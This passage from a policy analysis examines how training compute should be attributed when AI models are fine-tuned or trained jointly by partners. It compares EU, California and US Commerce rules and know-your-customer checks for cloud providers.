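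Under this proposal, Y counts 3 × 10^25 FLOP if it downloaded X's model independently. If X and Y are formal partners, the partnership counts 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, even if X published the base model before Y started using it. This is because the proposal makes an exception for resources that the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before work on the new model began. Partners might try to avoid the exception by waiting six months, but a regulator could respond that work on the new model began with X's run if the contract covered both stages.

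Composer 2 is slightly awkward to classify because Cursor used Kimi, an open model, through a commercial arrangement. If Cursor paid only for hosting, the exemption applies. If part of the fee was for the model, Kimi would look more like a purchase, and its compute would count.

| | Y reuses X's open model | X and Y are formal partners |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Y is at 37.5% and becomes a provider; total 1.1 × 10^26 | One model with 1.1 × 10^26; normally the partner that markets it is the provider |
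| SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | 1.1 × 10^26; Y is probably a frontier developer, X is not | 1.1 × 10^26; both are probably frontier developers |
| Proposal by Casper and colleagues | Y counts 3 × 10^25 | The partnership counts 1.1 × 10^26 |

The EU and US results would differ if Y added a little less compute. With 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, Y would add 31% of the compute already used and would not become a provider in the EU, but the model's total would be 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, still above the US threshold.

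### Whether compute should carry over

The case for counting inherited compute is that Y's model starts from X's weights and so has all the capabilities of X's model. Y could not have trained a model that capable from scratch with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original run didn't count, companies could avoid any threshold by training in stages.

The case against attributing X's compute to Y is that Y didn't use that compute, had no influence over how X used it, and may not know how much there was. If X's model is free to download, Y has added only its own training to what was already available.

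That last argument is persuasive for a student's small adjustment but not for Y. Training the open model alone took 8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the total for Y's model is higher. Any tests X carried out were on a weaker model. Not knowing the open model's training compute is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because anyone with the weights can estimate it from the parameter count and a rough figure for the training tokens.

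For a rule meant to find dangerous models, it therefore seems best to count inherited compute but to give duties to the later developer only if its own contribution is substantial. The EU's approach is close to this, but its one-third test exempts too much compute when the base model is very large. If a base model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, another company could add 9 × 10^25, more than X's entire run, without passing the test. Lawmakers could add a fixed limit, such as 10^25 FLOP, and apply whichever is lower. They could also add up successive modifications and make the company that takes the sum past the limit responsible. Each modifier would then have to publish its own compute figure along with the weights.

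No compute limit will catch every important change. Casper and colleagues point out that modest further training can substantially alter what a highly capable model does, so regulators also need a way to act on smaller modifications.

A count of how much computing companies use should exclude inherited compute. If ten companies each added 3 × 10^25 FLOP to X's model, the totals for their models, including inherited compute, would sum to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. The chips would have performed only 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, including X's original run.

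## Applying an attribution rule to cloud customers

Cloud providers that rent chips to developers could check the training compute those developers report, or find large unreported runs. But they often can't tell that a customer's run is joint.

### Customer verification and due diligence tiers

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, find out who owns the companies among them and look more closely at the risky ones. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require the same of companies that rent out computing for AI. Full checks would apply above a threshold in total operations, which a provider can calculate from the chip-hours it bills. The provider would ask what the computing was for and verify the customer's registration, directors and beneficial owners, meaning individuals who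 exercise substantial control over the company or own or control at least 25% of it.

Under the proposal, a provider would set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and a customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim also suggest lighter checks for everyone else, which would create due diligence tiers based on how much compute a customer uses.

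The examples below assume three tiers. In the basic tier, up to 10^25 FLOP, customers give only their name, contact details and means of payment. In the middle tier, between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the provider also verifies who owns the customer and asks about the customer's plans. In the top tier, above 10^26 FLOP, the provider also checks the source of the customer's funds and confirms that the customer has told the regulator about the run.

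Egan and Heim expect few customers to be near the threshold, because most use either far less compute or far more. They also note that orders of this size usually go through a sales team, so the provider should know the planned amount in advance. Their expectation about how few customers are near the threshold is less reliable for joint runs, because the partners in a very large run can each rent a moderate amount.

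### What a provider can observe

Providers already collect names, payment details and the IP addresses customers log in from, but *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that customers can fake much of this. Customers can hardly falsify the billing records, which show which chips they used and for how many hours. Providers also monitor power consumption and network traffic, and some measure how busy each chip is. Providers normally can't inspect a customer's code or data.

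These records are probably enough to distinguish a large training run from a service that answers users' questions. In one experiment that the paper cites, software classified AI workloads with 95% accuracy. A 5% error rate may still be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

None of this shows who else is funding a run or who will hold the weights. The provider sees the bank account A pays from, but not B's transfers to A. It might notice that other machines are involved, because the partners' computers have to exchange data during training. But Kryś and colleagues point out that the machines that trained INTELLECT-1 synchronised only every 38 minutes, and that developers could lengthen the interval to hide the pattern. They think such runs will be hard to detect unless providers share information.

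A customer's total can also be too high. Egan and Heim note that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as training itself. If A ran all its experiments on the account it used for training, it might reach the top tier without any partners.

### What each attribution rule requires

To apply full attribution, a cloud provider needs to know who the other participants are, and to apply control-based attribution, it needs the contract clause on rights to the weights. Under both rules it also needs the run's total compute, which it doesn't know if it hosts only part of the run. Proportional attribution requires the cost-sharing terms if the partners' shares depend on what they pay. If shares depend on chip-hours, the provider's own billing records may be enough, as long as the customer isn't renting for somebody else.

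| Information | Rule that needs it | Who could supply it | Who could check it | Confidentiality problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours the customer rents | All three | Provider | Provider, from its bills | Little, since the provider already has them |
| Total compute of the run | Full and control-based; sometimes proportional | Operator or coordinator | Regulator, by combining the hosts' records | Suggests how capable and expensive the model will be |
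| Identities of the other participants | Full | Customer or coordinator | Provider, from company registers; participants, by confirming their part | The partnership may still be secret |
| Cost-sharing terms | Proportional | Partners, from their agreement | Auditor or regulator | Reveal prices and each partner's costs |
| Clause on rights to the weights | Control-based | Partners, from their agreement | Regulator, by reading the whole agreement | Reveals plans to use or sell the model |

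A company register can confirm that B exists but not that B is taking part.

Confidentiality is a serious obstacle because several large cloud providers develop their own models, so a customer that shows its provider a partnership agreement may be showing it to a competitor. Belfield (2025) observes in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that planned compute figures can give competitors insight into a developer's costs and its model's performance. Belfield thinks that sharing this information with a government should not raise competition concerns, but that sharing it privately between competitors might. It would therefore be better for a regulator to read the agreement and tell the provider only which tier applies.

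### The running example in the cloud

Suppose A rents compute for its 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP from a cloud provider. B uses its own machines for its 0.54 × 10^26, and university C uses a public supercomputer for its 0.36 × 10^26. A needs about 26,500 H100 chips for 100 days, or 64 million chip-hours. Assuming 40% utilisation, the provider estimates that A used 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts A in the middle tier.

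| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cloud provider sees | 0.9 × 10^26, middle tier | Nothing | Nothing |
| Full attribution | 1.8 × 10^26, top tier | 1.8 × 10^26, top tier | 1.8 × 10^26, top tier |
| Proportional attribution | 0.9 × 10^26, middle tier | 0.54 × 10^26, middle tier | 0.36 × 10^26, middle tier |
| Control-based attribution | 1.8 × 10^26, top tier | 0, basic tier | 0, basic tier |

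The provider gets the same result for A as proportional attribution, although it has only counted what it rents out.

A's tier also depends on the utilisation the provider assumes. At peak speed, 64 million chip-hours would amount to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so any assumed utilisation above about 44% would put A in the top tier. A cautious provider might therefore check A fully even if it didn't know about the partners.

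The suggested warnings would alert the provider on day 56, when A reached 50% of the top threshold, and on day 89, when A reached 80% and most of the training was over. But the order alone amounts to 90% of the threshold, so the provider has good reason to ask at the start whether A is also using other machines.

Nobody checks B unless the scheme also covers companies that use their own chips. Egan and Heim leave open whether it should, while *Governing Through the Cloud* would include these companies so that they can't avoid the rules by calling their use internal. The supercomputing centre would have to check university C just as a commercial provider would check a customer.

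Now suppose A rents all 53,000 chips, and B and C reimburse it for 30% and 20% of the cost. The account shows 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the provider puts A in the top tier, as full and control-based attribution would. Proportional attribution would put A in the middle tier, but the provider could know this only from the cost-sharing terms.

B and C no longer appear in any host's records. A check on A's beneficial owners won't reveal them either, because they own no part of A. B pays for 30% of the run, but the 25% test applies to shares in the customer. This gap would matter most if B were a company that couldn't legally rent the chips itself. Egan and Heim would treat unclear funding as a sign of high risk, which might lead the provider to B's payments. They would also have providers investigate anyone a customer sublets its machines to, but B might never use the machines directly.

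A joint company would make the partners only slightly easier to find. If A, B and C owned 50%, 30% and 20% of it, an individual would need to own half of A or five-sixths of B to hold 25% of the joint company indirectly. Unless somebody exercised substantial control, the check could easily find no beneficial owner.

If the three partners rented from the same cloud provider, they would all be in the middle tier. The provider would then have its best chance of recognising a joint run, because it could see the three groups of machines exchanging data.

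### Whom the official proposals would have checked

Three American texts from 2024 describe who must undergo checks or report, and none of them appears to be in force.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in January of that year, would require US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their foreign beneficial owners, using the same 25% test. Providers would collect names, addresses, contact details, sources of payment and internet addresses. They would also have to report any transaction they knew of that could allow a foreign person to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. A provider that deliberately avoided the facts would count as knowing them.

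The Bureau of Industry and Security does not discuss independent partners in a joint run when it explains who counts as an owner or a reseller. If A were American and B and C French, the provider would not have to verify any of them when A opened the account. That might change if A passed part of the account on to its partners, because the proposal covers resale to foreign persons.

The duty to report training runs came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has been revoked. The identity checks come from an order President Trump signed in January 2021, which the revocation didn't affect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

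Export controls can already require a provider to look beyond the account holder. According to Kharon, the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that cloud services used to train models for Chinese companies may require a licence if the provider knows of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A partner like B could therefore affect whether a licence is needed, even if only A had an account.

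Commerce's proposed reporting rule of September 2024 concerned developers rather than cloud customers. In a passage that Belfield quotes, the department says the government needs information about the cybersecurity of "companies developing dual-use foundation models", its term for powerful general models that could threaten security. The phrase could cover every partner developing a model, but it leaves unclear whether each must report or one can report for all. This proposal also depended on the revoked order, and no final rule appears to have followed.

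The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to establish the identity, business purpose and source of payment of any customer who used enough compute to train a "covered model". The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's machines.

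A covered model was mainly one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and A's rental alone is too small for that. But the bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A's rental would be enough for this, so the operator might have had to ask A about its plans, and A would have had to say that it was training a covered model with its partners.

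The bill's definition of a cluster creates another gap. A cluster needed a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, but A's 26,500 chips reach only about 2.6 × 10^19. Unless they were part of a much larger cluster, the operator would have had no duties.

The bill has no rule for joint customers and doesn't define "customer". Its definition of a person includes joint ventures and groups acting in concert, so an operator could perhaps have treated the three partners as one customer. But the bill doesn't expressly require the operator to look for B and C. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* lists it as defunct.

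### Practical designs

*Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that providers ask large customers what they intend to do and compare the answers with their actual use. Providers could also ask these customers to declare joint participants. A would name B and university C, state the planned total of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, list the other hosts and say who will receive the weights. The provider could then place A in the right tier under full or control-based attribution without seeing the partnership agreement.

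Providers would have to request the declaration from customers in the middle tier, since A would otherwise never have to make one. Partners could still avoid declaring if each stayed in the basic tier, but a run of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP would then need at least 18 partners.

A single provider would struggle to detect a false declaration. It could confirm that A used 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, but it couldn't check what happened on other machines. A regulator that received declarations from every host could look for inconsistencies, such as a partner that one customer named and another left out.

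Some customers would probably try to evade the checks, as bank customers did. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, customers began splitting their transactions into smaller amounts, and lawmakers later made this a crime, as Egan and Heim recount. A compute law could similarly prohibit dividing a run among accounts to avoid checks, while allowing partners to share a run for other reasons.

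If A filed for all the partners, as one member of a shareholder group can, the regulator could give A a reference number for the run, and B and C would confirm their parts. Each partner would give the number to its cloud provider, and the regulator would tell the provider which tier applied. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes a simpler version for a single developer, in which the provider, before granting access, asks for proof that the developer has notified the government. With a shared number, the provider would not need to see the partners' contract, but the regulator would have to answer providers' queries quickly. Partners could hide a run by not filing, so the provider would still need to ask its large customers about partners.

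Without a regulator, providers would have to compare records among themselves. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict this, although the authorities have accepted the sharing of information about cybersecurity threats. Egan and Heim also mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Two hosts could use it to match run numbers, but it would find no match if the partners had given the hosts different numbers for the same run.

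Lawmakers might also set a minimum share, so that a partner with 1% of a run isn't put in the top tier. A 25% minimum, as in the beneficial ownership test, would leave out university C. A 5% minimum would include it, but 21 equal partners would all fall below it. Also, 5% of a 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP run is 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as A rents in the example. A safer rule would ignore a party only if it supplied less than 5% of the run's compute and less than 10^25 FLOP, didn't direct the run and had no right to the weights. The lead filer would count regardless of its share.

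Providers could also use one rule for triggering checks and another for compiling totals. A provider would record two figures for each customer. The first would be the full size of the largest run the customer takes part in, which the provider would use to choose the tier. The second would be only the compute that the customer's account used. A's figures would be 1.8 × 10^26 and 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Only the second figure should be added up across hosts, since the first counts a joint run once for each partner.

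*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests giving governments anonymous, aggregated figures on compute use, and the second column would work for that. If A rented everything, the total would still be right, although all 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP would appear under A. The cost-sharing terms would be needed only to work out how much each partner had used.
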